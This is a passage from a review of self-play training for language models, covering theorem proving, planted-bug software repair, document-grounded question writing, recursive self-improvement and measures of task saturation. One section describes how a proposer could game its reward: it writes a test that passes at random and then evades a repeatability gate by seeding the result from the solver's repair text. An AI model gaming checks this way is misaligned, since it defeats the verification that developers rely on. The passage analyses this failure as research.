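STP generated 51.3 billion tokens, roughly eight times as many as the main SGS run. The SGS run counts as long because it returned to the same targets more than 230 times. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own target set, SGS overtook it after about a million attempts.

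STP bases its conjectures on theorems the solver has already proved, while SGS uses theorems the solver has not proved. A variation on a proved theorem is likely to be provable, but it may not lead to anything new. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting statements were diverse, and that STP's training could become unstable as the tasks shifted.

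### Mathematics from axioms alone

Both systems start from models that have already learned a lot of human mathematics. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that instead starts with random weights and the axioms of one subject: propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, which studies operations such as addition and rotation.

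Minimo starts with a model that has random weights and would write gibberish, so a program restricts each token to those that can still lead to a well-formed statement. The model then guides a search for a proof. At first it proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, but failed searches can also produce theorems. While searching for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0, the model might prove 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo stores as a new theorem with its proof. Without this step, which Poesia and colleagues call hindsight relabelling, the model ended up writing only easy conjectures.

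Over five iterations of 200 conjectures each, the average proof of a model's own group theory conjectures grew from 2.67 to 5 steps, and the longest from 4 to 9. The model also became better at proving human-written theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game, none of which it had trained on. It proved four of the logic theorems only after the final iteration. Self-play can therefore start from almost nothing, but the gains were shrinking in the last iterations.

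The harder conjectures were mostly longer ones. The conjecture with the longest proof in the final iteration stated that, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where multiplying by e changes nothing. It mostly repeats multiplication by e, much as the deeper arithmetic expressions in the previous section needed only more additions and subtractions.

Poesia and colleagues trace this to the fact that Minimo never adds a proved theorem to its library. Every proof has to start again from the axioms. Suppose that each of ten results uses the previous one twice and adds one step of its own. If L(k) is the length of the proof of result k without any stored results, then

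L(k) = 2L(k − 1) + 1, with L(1) = 1,

so L(10) = 1,023. A system that stores each result as a lemma needs only ten short proofs. A growing library would thus give the solver shortcuts whose savings increase with the size of the task, which is what distinguished multiplication from the two-step macros. It would also need a way to choose which results are worth keeping.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) give conditions under which the supply of provable theorems does not run out. They treat theorems as points in a network, and the proposer moves from known theorems to neighbouring ones by a random walk. If the network is well connected and the solver learns as they assume, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially.

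That is an answer to whether theorems run out, but the number of theorems is a poor measure of novelty, as the 12.8 billion arithmetic expressions of depth 3 showed. Because proposers tend to write artificially complex theorems, Chen and Li also add a measure of diversity, based on how closely neighbouring theorems are connected, and a proposer that tries to increase that diversity.

### AlphaProof and the proofs of 2026

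AlphaProof used self-generated problems on a larger scale and for a narrower purpose. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a language model translated about a million human-written problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements and trained on the proofs it found.

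At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of each contest problem and trained on its proofs of them to try to solve the original. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and another system solved the geometry problem. Some solutions took up to three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Bailey and colleagues note that a fixed Gemini model wrote the variations, so the proposer never learned, as in their own third version. A fixed proposer may be enough for solving one problem in a few days, because the solver has less time to exhaust the proposer's variations. The contest result also depended on earlier training with human-written problems, so it doesn't show what the variations alone contributed.

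AI systems have since gone far beyond contest problems. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with an internal version of Claude, and that independent checks in Lean confirmed the proof. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Understanding AI) also reports two solutions of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

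These results rule out a low limit on what language models can prove. They don't show whether self-generated tasks raised that limit, because we can't tell from a finished proof how the model was trained. They could count as evidence for self-play only if Anthropic or OpenAI described the training. People also contributed to the work. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

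### Planting and repairing bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play in which one model plants bugs in real software projects and repairs them. The model receives a working copy of each project, but no bug reports or instructions for running its tests.

As proposer, the model works out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it gets the broken code and a description of the missing tests, and a repair counts only if all the original tests pass. A validation step checks that the tests passed before the change and that some failed after it. It also restores each altered file separately and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass, which keeps the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant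 edits.

Some failed repairs become new tasks, in which the solver has to fix both the original bug and the mistakes in its own earlier attempt. These errors are more natural than bugs made by deleting code.

After 150 updates of self-play training, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written issues and tests. The benchmark issues are described in ordinary language and the self-play tasks never were, so the skill carried over to a different kind of request.

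Rewarding difficulty contributed almost nothing, since a proposer rewarded for any valid bug did nearly as well as one whose reward depended on the solve rate. Wei and colleagues think that the solve rate is too noisy, and that a single number gives the proposer too little information about what to change. The instructions mattered more. When simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and letting it also undo past changes from the project's history worked best. Continuing to write new bugs also beat training only on those from earlier runs.

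The scores were still rising after 150 updates, so this run doesn't show where the method saturates. The model also had no reinforcement learning before this run, so some of the improvement may have been the early gain that any such training brings.

### Saturation in repository self-play

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found much smaller gains when they reimplemented this method with a different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and only 101 source issues. They first had the solver try to repair each of 63 generated bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three, so only the other 13 provided any signal for GRPO. A teacher model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so many of these tasks were solvable but too hard for the solver.

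SWE-growth has the solver imitate the teacher's repairs of such bugs and then attempt them again. Tasks on which the solver now sometimes succeeds, but less often than the teacher, go into reinforcement learning. The proposer earns a reward for bugs that are useful at either stage. The scores after the final round were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
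| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play alone | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| (The teacher itself) | 38.5 | 42.1 |

TerminalBench tests command-line work, which none of the training tasks covered. Scores vary by one or two points between evaluations, so the 1.4-point gain from self-play alone on SWE-bench Pro may be little more than noise. The difference from Wei and colleagues' 7.8 points has several possible causes, including Liang and colleagues' smaller set of source tasks and their model's different training history.

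When SWE-growth was run until it stopped improving on a separate set of problems, it reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro with 101 source tasks, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. Using about ten times as many source tasks raised the plateau by 1.3 points. On TerminalBench, the run with 1,000 source tasks scored lowest, at 16.1%, compared with 17.5% for the run with 101. All three runs scored well above the untrained model's 11.0%, so practice on repository bugs carried over to command-line work, but adding source tasks didn't reliably increase that benefit.

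Liang and colleagues also report that, after one round, the solver fixed 20 benchmark issues that neither its earlier version nor the teacher had fixed. In a slightly larger comparison with its earlier version, it fixed 65 issues that the earlier version had not, but failed on 44 that the earlier version had fixed. With so many changes in both directions, chance could account for many of the 20. Only repeated attempts could show whether the earlier version and the teacher were unable to fix those issues.

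### Why games are different

A board game keeps its difficulty at the right level without any reward for a proposer. Suppose a program plays a copy of itself, with the sides drawn at random. By symmetry, it is as likely to win as to lose, whether it is a beginner or a world champion. If it scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and d is the probability of a draw, its average score is zero and the variance is

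Var = (1 − d)/2 · 1² + (1 − d)/2 · (−1)² = 1 − d.

The outcome therefore stays informative as long as the games aren't all draws.

The same formula shows when learning stops. Two players who know noughts and crosses well always draw, so d = 1, the variance is zero and neither learns anything more. In any finite game without chance or hidden information, each side has a best result it can force, and more play cannot improve that result. Chess and Go are so large that AlphaZero could become superhuman while still learning from its games, but it learned only about those games. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about Absolute Zero. They argue that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python, but not what real software projects contain.

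An opponent that keeps changing doesn't guarantee progress either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock will choose paper, the next version will choose scissors, and the one after that will choose rock again, so each version beats the last without the player improving overall.

The proposer and solver don't have symmetric roles, as players in a board game do. A program has to play chess well to beat a chess opponent, but a proposer can earn its full reward without any useful skill. In an extreme example from Wei and colleagues, the proposer writes a test that passes at random 20% of the time. A gate could reject tests whose results change from run to run, but the proposer could get around this by computing the random number from the text of the solver's repair, so that the same repair always gets the same result. The task would then pass the kind of repeatability check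 that Absolute Zero uses, and the solver could never learn to do better.

A proposer can also fail less deceptively by controlling difficulty in only one way, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers or nesting arithmetic expressions more and more deeply. Wei and colleagues call such a proposer the tunnel-vision challenger. They conclude that more self-play isn't always better in this setting, and recommend basing tasks on varied real material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

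SGS suggests a different compromise, since its trained proposer did better than its frozen one even over a long run. The trained proposer could change a lot, but every theorem it wrote had to relate to a target the solver hadn't yet proved. The proposer without targets had more freedom but did no better than the baseline.

The rules of chess determine the starting position and what counts as winning. Poesia and colleagues point out that the axioms of mathematics determine only whether a proof is valid, not which theorem to prove. Mathematics has no final theorem, so it has no equivalent of the draw that perfect players always reach in noughts and crosses. But someone has to choose the theorems, and in SGS, people supplied the targets.

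## Outside material, larger models and successive model generations

SGS kept finding new proofs for 200 rounds, but people had given it the target theorems. Liu and colleagues, who reviewed the early plateaus in other systems, argue that a self-play loop can't improve indefinitely without outside information. They also think that the proposer and verifier must keep up with the solver, and that the solver's capacity must grow.

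### Three proposed requirements

Writing a task and checking an answer are often easier than solving the task, so a model can train a solver that becomes better than the model is now. As the solver improves, the old tasks become too easy, and the proposer and verifier have to improve with it. Sharing weights among the three doesn't guarantee this, because practice at solving may not make a model better at writing tasks. One remedy is to have the improved solver write a program first, and then have the model write the task that the program solves.

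The difference in difficulty also has to suit the solver. If solving is far harder than proposing, the tasks are like noise to the solver and it learns nothing. Liu and colleagues consider the difference very small for grammar correction and large for mathematics, and suggest that it may be reversed in healthcare, presumably because checking advice can take more expertise than giving it.

Capacity includes the number of parameters and the computation the solver can spend on each task. A solver with too few parameters can't store the structure in new tasks. A solver with a fixed token limit fails long tasks because it runs out of tokens, as happened with the depth-7 arithmetic expressions. The formal argument is that a larger family of models can always describe the data at least as briefly as a smaller family that it contains. But this applies to the total description, which includes structure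 and apparent noise, so it doesn't guarantee that a larger solver finds more structure. The amount of structure found fell for the largest solvers in the paper's own measurements.

They think the proposer should actively search for outside material that bears on the solver's recent failures and write tasks that require it. A fixed set of material is often too hard early in training and too easy later.

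The paper supports all three requirements only with arguments. Its two small experiments measure how much learnable structure a loop's tasks contain, but don't compare a loop that meets a requirement with one that doesn't.

Other experiments support updating the proposer as the solver improves. After SCOPE's first iteration, Kwan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter solver for two more iterations, either updating the proposer or leaving it frozen. The average score rose by 3.4 points with the updated proposer and 0.8 with the frozen one. The solver's average mark rose to 0.71 on the frozen proposer's tasks but stayed near 0.5 on the updated proposer's.

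However, SCOPE's solver improved even though the verifier stayed frozen throughout. The model that wrote the marking criteria needed a certain level of ability, but ability beyond that hardly helped. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with one half that size lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left specific facts out of its criteria, which let any answer on the right topic meet them. Using a 32-billion-parameter model raised the average by only 0.5 points.

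There is less evidence on model size. Absolute Zero's larger models improved for longer than its smallest one, but they were larger from the start. None of the loops described so far adds parameters between rounds.

### Answers, suggestions and responses

Outside material can give the loop answers, suggest what to practise, or respond to what the solver does.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers from documents. The Challenger reads a passage of up to 5,992 tokens and writes a question and its answer. The same model then attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage. Because the answer comes from the text, the loop needs neither an interpreter nor a majority vote, and it can cover subjects other than mathematics and code. The Challenger can still misread the passage, but this error doesn't depend on how many of the eight attempts agree.

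If p is the share of correct attempts, the Challenger's reward for a valid question is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The Challenger earns a reward of 1 when the solver gets four of eight attempts right, 0.82 when it gets two right and 0.04 when it gets none right. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options gives two correct answers out of eight on average, so the Challenger can earn a high reward for asking about an obscure fact that the solver can only guess. Training on that question might teach the solver a new fact but not a new computation. The Challenger's instructions discourage such questions by asking for problems that take several steps and don't require the document. The solver's mathematics scores also rose by 8.9 points on average, so it must have practised more than recall.

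*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) introduces R-Few, which uses a small amount of human data (1% to 5%) to guide the questions the model writes. These examples keep the proposer from drifting, although they don't contain the answers to its new questions. The unproved theorems in SGS had a similar function.

An interactive environment can supply outcomes that nobody wrote in advance. Python interpreters and proof checkers do this in a limited way, by returning a result for each attempt. *Agent0* (2025) combines self-play with tools that the model uses while it reasons. In *SPADE* (2026), the model writes whole environments, such as games or tool-use tasks, as Python programs. Each program defines the states, the available actions, how an action changes the state and what earns a reward.

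*SPADE* also keeps a memory of past environments with a *regret* score for each. Regret usually means the best possible score minus the player's score. A solver that guesses coin flips wins half the time, but its regret is zero because no player can do better. Regret is therefore a better guide than the solve rate to what a solver can learn. However, calculating it requires estimating the best possible score, which is hard when no stronger player exists.

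An environment that the model writes can require new computations, but it can't add facts about the world. If a model writes a simulated shop, the customers behave according to what the model has learned about customers, including any errors. A solver that trains there may become very good at the simulation without learning where it differs from real shops.

In SCOPE, the solver has to search real documents, because the marking criteria depend on an article it hasn't seen. Kwan and colleagues state this condition as

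I(G; d | q) > 0,

where G is the set of criteria, d the article and q the task. Even someone who knows the task must be able to learn more about the criteria from the article. Otherwise, the solver could meet them without finding anything out.

One experiment tested what the solver had learned by combining the first iteration's searches with the third iteration's answer-writing, and the reverse. On questions that require linking several articles, better searching added 3.6 points and better writing added 0.9. On simpler factual questions, better searching added 0.6 points and better writing added 2.7. The solver had improved at both finding outside information and using it.

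### Loops with and without outside material

SPICE raised four base models' average scores on mathematics and general reasoning by 5.7 to 11.9 points. Liu, Jin and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on these models, and SPICE beat both methods on all four. They report that SPICE produced smaller gains without the documents.

The tests of DiagEvo by Wei and colleagues provide a comparison from a different group. These are averages over nine benchmarks:

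| System | Outside material | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 41.8 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R-Zero | None | 47.9 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| SPICE | Documents | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| R-Few | 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 | – |
| DARC | Documents and set difficulty levels | 52.2 | 56.3 | 40.6 |
| DiagEvo | A model that diagnoses errors | 53.5 | 57.4 | 41.9 |

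SPICE leads R-Zero by 2.3 points on the first model, 0.1 on the second and 3.5 on the third. R-Few leads R-Zero by 2.0 and 1.3 points. These leads are modest, and they are less certain because Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but copied the results for Absolute Zero, SPICE, R-Few and DARC from the DARC paper. A difference of a few tenths of a point could come from the evaluation.

DiagEvo has the highest averages without using any outside tasks or documents, which suggests that documents aren't indispensable, at least over a few rounds. But its diagnosing model is an outside source, since it has had instruction training that the base solver lacks. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter diagnosing model with a 235-billion-parameter one raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average by only 0.8 points, so the outside model's size explains little of the lead.

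Documents can also replace prompts that people have written or selected. On two models, SCOPE scored higher than training on about 9,000 such prompts (34.8 against 33.4, and 43.1 against 41.5), and on a third it scored slightly lower (38.5 against 39.0). Kwan and colleagues didn't compare SCOPE in the same way with a loop that had no documents, so this result doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

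### Whether a fixed collection only postpones saturation

Liu and colleagues argue that adding a fixed collection of documents doesn't solve the problem, because the loop keeps training on the same material. They count SPICE among the systems with this limit, but also cite it as evidence that a model can keep writing new questions about the same text, with richer reasoning needed to answer them. Both claims could be true, because a page of physics contains a limited number of facts, but someone can go on deriving consequences from them for a long time. Whether those consequences require new computations depends on the proposer.

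The SPICE run was too short to show whether self-generated tasks keep expanding or saturate. With 128 passages in each of 640 iterations, it drew 81,920 passages from 20,000 documents, or about four per document. Both roles were still changing: between steps 200 and 640, a frozen solver's success rate on the Challenger's questions fell from 55% to 35%, and the improving solver's success rate on a frozen Challenger's questions rose from 55% to 85%. But a proposer that wrote ever more deeply nested arithmetic expressions would produce the same pattern, so these rates can't distinguish expansion from recycling.

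SCOPE's gains were smaller in the third iteration than in the first on all three models. They were 6.5, 2.1 and 1.8 points on one model, 5.1, 2.1 and 0.6 on another, and 2.0, 2.2 and 1.2 on the third. SCOPE can't have run out of text, because it drew on Wikipedia and each iteration had only 20 solver updates. Something else must have limited the gains, perhaps the frozen judge, the four types of task the proposer could write, or the solver itself.

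SWE-growth tests this more directly. With ten times as many source tasks, it still plateaued, only 1.3 points higher. A similar test of SPICE would train one run on 2,000 documents and another on 20,000 until both levelled off, then give the smaller run new documents. If that run started improving again, its original documents had been the limit.

### From one run to a chain of models

In recursive self-improvement, each model would help produce the next one, which might be larger or have a different design. An older model could write its successor's training tasks, as in Liu and colleagues' proposal to train a larger solver with a smaller proposer and verifier. This would add capacity at every generation but wouldn't necessarily make the next improvement easier.

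Sunehag defines *recursive gain* to capture that difference. Let w_r(λ) now be the least work with which system r can produce a successor that is better than r by a given amount, using at most λ symbols of additional input. If r₀ helped to produce r₁, there is recursive gain when

w_r₁(λ) < w_r₀(λ).

Recursive gain also occurs if r₁ can make a larger improvement than r₀ could with the same work and input. By this standard, recursive self-improvement requires such gains over successive generations.

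Each improvement must be measured relative to the system that produces it. A model that scores 68% will reach 70% more easily than one that scores 60%, even if it is no better at improving models. Suppose a model needs 1,000 GPU-hours to produce a successor with half its error rate. The gain is recursive if the successor needs fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours to halve the error rate again.

As with the search for a single routine, the savings from improvements of one size must run out, because each improvement saves at least one step. A longer chain requires larger improvements or more input.

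SCOPE comes close to testing this within a single run. In the second iteration, the same number of solver updates added 2.2 points with the updated proposer and about 0.2 with the frozen one, so the updated proposer was clearly better for training the next solver. But this comparison leaves out the work of training the proposer. The third iteration added only 1.2 points, though a point may be harder to gain at a higher score. Updating the proposer can therefore be worthwhile even when each improvement takes more work than the last.

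A stronger model isn't necessarily a better proposer. SPICE outperformed training the solver on questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model on all four base models.

### Faster progress without recursive gain

Progress can speed up in calendar time while improvements become more expensive. In this invented example, each improvement takes 50% more work than the one before, but the work a laboratory can do each week doubles:

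| Improvement | Work required | Work per week | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Second | 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 |
| Third | 2,250 | 400 | 5.6 |

Someone who saw only the release dates would see acceleration, although there is no recursive gain.

The same can happen when machines take over work from people. If an improvement requires h hours of human work and m hours of machine work, and the laboratory can do these at rates of a and b per day, it takes at least

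max(h/a, m/b)

days. Suppose 4,000 researcher-hours at 400 a day take 10 days, while 10,000 GPU-hours at 5,000 a day take two. If AI agents reduce the human work to 1,000 hours but double the machine work, the minimum falls from 10 days to four.

Sunehag describes how this might happen across the industry. Developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion code contributions on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Selected public code becomes training data for new models, which therefore learn partly from code that earlier models helped write. People choose many of the projects, and tests and reviews help determine which code is kept, so this isn't a closed loop.

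Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition for self-amplifying progress as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further research becomes harder. With a = 1.2, χ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, R is 0.75, so the effects of an improvement shrink with each generation. If better testing raises χ to 0.8, R becomes 1.2 and the effects grow.

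In the basic model, more computing power speeds up progress without changing R. Progress can therefore be fast while R is below 1, and R can exceed 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating. R can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder.

Laboratories that learn from one another can pass the threshold together. Suppose an improvement at either of two competing laboratories leads to 0.7 of an equivalent improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain growth alone, but together they would, because each improvement leads to a total of 1.1 more. Burtsev gives illustrative scenarios and doesn't estimate R for any real laboratory.

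### The case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to AI research but progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. AI agents can already lower a single measure such as a model's test loss, but Lambert considers this a very different skill from making many ideas work together, as the best researchers do. Most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert also expects more repetition and waste as laboratories add agents and computing power, which resembles recycling in a self-play loop.

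Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a dispute about the supply of training material. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to develop a learning method that needs far less data and transfers between fields. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so such a method is possible. Models could then practise mostly in digital environments and use a little human data to check that the method works elsewhere.

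Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Running a chip factory or choosing good research projects depends on knowledge nobody has written down or studies nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded their work, collecting the data and learning to use it would take a long time. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading laboratories, says that building them depends on a few human experts and that rushing the work produces "slop".

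The self-play results support each side on different kinds of task. Practice on self-generated tasks has carried over from Python to mathematics and from planted bugs to real software issues, as Davidson's view would suggest. But a computer could check attempts at those tasks quickly. When the answer depends on a six-month experiment, a better proposer can choose a better experiment but still has to wait for the result.

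### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well its base models predict the company's own code. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. The decline accelerated steeply in 2026.

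OpenAI argues that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. But it attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He notes that OpenAI changed how it split text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible.

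METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research and unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports METR's tentative estimate of that share as 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make substantial, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

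These findings count against Lambert's March 2026 forecast of roughly linear progress. They are evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but they don't establish recursive gain, because that would require knowing whether each comparable improvement took less work, including the AI agents' work.

OpenAI's pretraining loss curve is weak evidence about self-generated training tasks. OpenAI's post doesn't attribute any of the fall in loss to them, and AI can speed up research in many other ways, such as writing code or running experiments. A successful self-play loop might not affect the curve at all, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training.

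The Anthropic study found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR examined the supply of useful tasks. A laboratory could measure the contribution of self-generated tasks by training the same successor twice with equal computing power, once on tasks from the latest model and once on tasks from its predecessor.

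## How to measure expansion and recycling

A flat test score can mean that a loop has run out of new tasks or that its solver can no longer learn from them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the tasks directly, and some of these methods don't require problems with known answers.

### Comparing each round with the last

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure called *learnable information gain*. After each round, they train a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's. If ℓ(D) is the average number of bits per token that the small model needs to predict a data set D, the gain in round t is

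Cₜ = ℓ(Dₜ) − ℓ(Dₜ₋₁),

where the small model has trained only on Dₜ₋₁. During expansion, new kinds of task should keep the gain above zero. During recycling, each round resembles the last, so the gain should be close to zero.

Wang and colleagues ran a simple loop on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds and tested the solver on problems from MATH. They introduce this run as R-Zero but later call it "Vanilla", and they report a separate R-Zero run that peaked later. The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. They date the start of the decline to round 9, which would mean the zero gain gave six rounds of warning, but accuracy had already dropped to 38.3% by round 8.

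Reward variance, the solver's entropy and two measures of text diversity fluctuated throughout and were not useful as warning signs. The number of different correct solution paths the solver found for each problem in a fixed set of 500 was more informative. With eight attempts per problem, it averaged 2.7 in round 3, 2.1 in round 8 and 1.4 in round 15.

Wang and colleagues also monitored five other methods. One was SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. Their stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below that threshold for two rounds in a row. Accuracy on MATH, in per cent, was as follows for the five other methods:

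| Method | Rule stops at round | Accuracy there | Best round | Accuracy there | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 6 | 44.9 | 9 | 45.4 | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 6 | 46.6 | 7 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 7 | 47.2 | 9 | 48.3 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 8 | 47.9 | 9 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 7 | 48.4 | 8 | 49.9 | 45.5 |

The rule averaged 46.32% over all six runs, compared with 39.01% at round 15 and 47.15% at the best round. Stopping when accuracy on labelled problems had not improved for two rounds gave 47.01%. The gain is therefore a good substitute when there are no labelled problems, but they work slightly better when available.

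The table also shows R-Diverse declining after round 8. Li and colleagues had run it for only five iterations, and it improved in each one, so its remedies for repetition seem to delay the decline without preventing it.

Accuracy kept rising for at least a round after the gain had fallen almost to zero. A gain near zero means that the tasks have stopped changing, but a solver can still improve for a while by practising familiar ones.

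Measuring the gain also requires a suitable reference. When Wang and colleagues switched a run from mathematics to coding but kept the small model from the last mathematics round, the warning came two rounds after the peak. When they instead used a small model trained on the first coding round, the warning came one round before the peak. Differences in length and formatting mattered less, since removing them left the warning in the same round.

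### Why the gain can hide a loss of variety

Suppose the small model has learned the last round's distribution p exactly, and the new tasks come from a distribution q. Leaving aside the averaging over tokens, an old task costs H(p) bits on average. A new one costs H(q) + KL(q‖p), by the same identity as for a model that trains on its own output. Subtracting gives

C = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

The gain is therefore the divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. The divergence is never negative, but the change in entropy is negative when variety shrinks, so the two terms can cancel.

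In this invented example, a loop writes only two types of task, A and B, and the solver can already do both:

| Last round | New round | KL divergence (bits) | Entropy change (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A | 90% A | +0.53 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 90% A | 100% A | +0.15 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| 90% A | 10% A | +2.54 | 0 | +2.54 |

In the first row, the small model assigns equal probability to A and B, so its loss is one bit on either type. The gain is therefore zero for any new mixture, even though variety has shrunk. In the second row, type B disappears and the gain turns negative, so a negative gain may be a sign of collapse.

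The third row is more troubling because a loop that alternated between 90% A and 90% B would have a gain of 2.54 bits in every round without ever adding a new task type. Li and colleagues call this pattern the local diversity illusion. Training the small model on all earlier rounds would fix this, because the model would then assign substantial probability to both types.

Random text would produce a very high gain. If the small model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs at least log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits on average to encode each random token. A gate would probably reject such text, but it would accept a sum of 200 random digits, which has a definite answer. The small model needs at least 3.3 bits on average to encode each digit, since nothing in the text helps to predict it, yet the solver needs only addition. Despite its name, learnable information gain measures how unfamiliar the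 tasks are, not whether a solver can learn anything from them.

### Estimating epiplexity from a learning curve

Epiplexity, the amount of structure that a limited learner can extract from data, is meant to exclude noise. Liu and colleagues estimate it in self-play with a *prequential* method, which measures how well a learner predicts each token before training on it. Let Zᵢ be the i-th token, Pᵢ the learner just before it trains on that token and P_M the learner at the end. The estimate is

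S ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)].

This is the area between the learning curve and the final loss. Suppose a learner reads four batches of 1,000 tokens and has the same final loss on each:

| Data | Loss on each batch when first seen (bits per token) | Final loss | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich structure | 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2 | 2 | 3,700 |
| Simple repetition | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
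| Random tokens | 15.6, 15.6, 15.6, 15.6 | 15.6 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues had little data, so they trained their learners on it for several passes. Memorising the examples would lower the final loss and inflate the estimate. To limit this, they stopped at the pass with the smallest sum of epiplexity per token and loss on a held-out tenth of the data.

In the first experiment, three proposer models wrote Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, and learners of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on those tasks. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity. Tasks from Qwen3-4B scored highest, ahead of those from the older and much larger Qwen2.5-14B. Induction tasks, in which the solver writes a program from examples, scored far higher than the other two kinds.

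Their second experiment followed a 3-billion-parameter model through nine iterations of self-play. The estimates, in thousands of bits, were as follows:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Abduction | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
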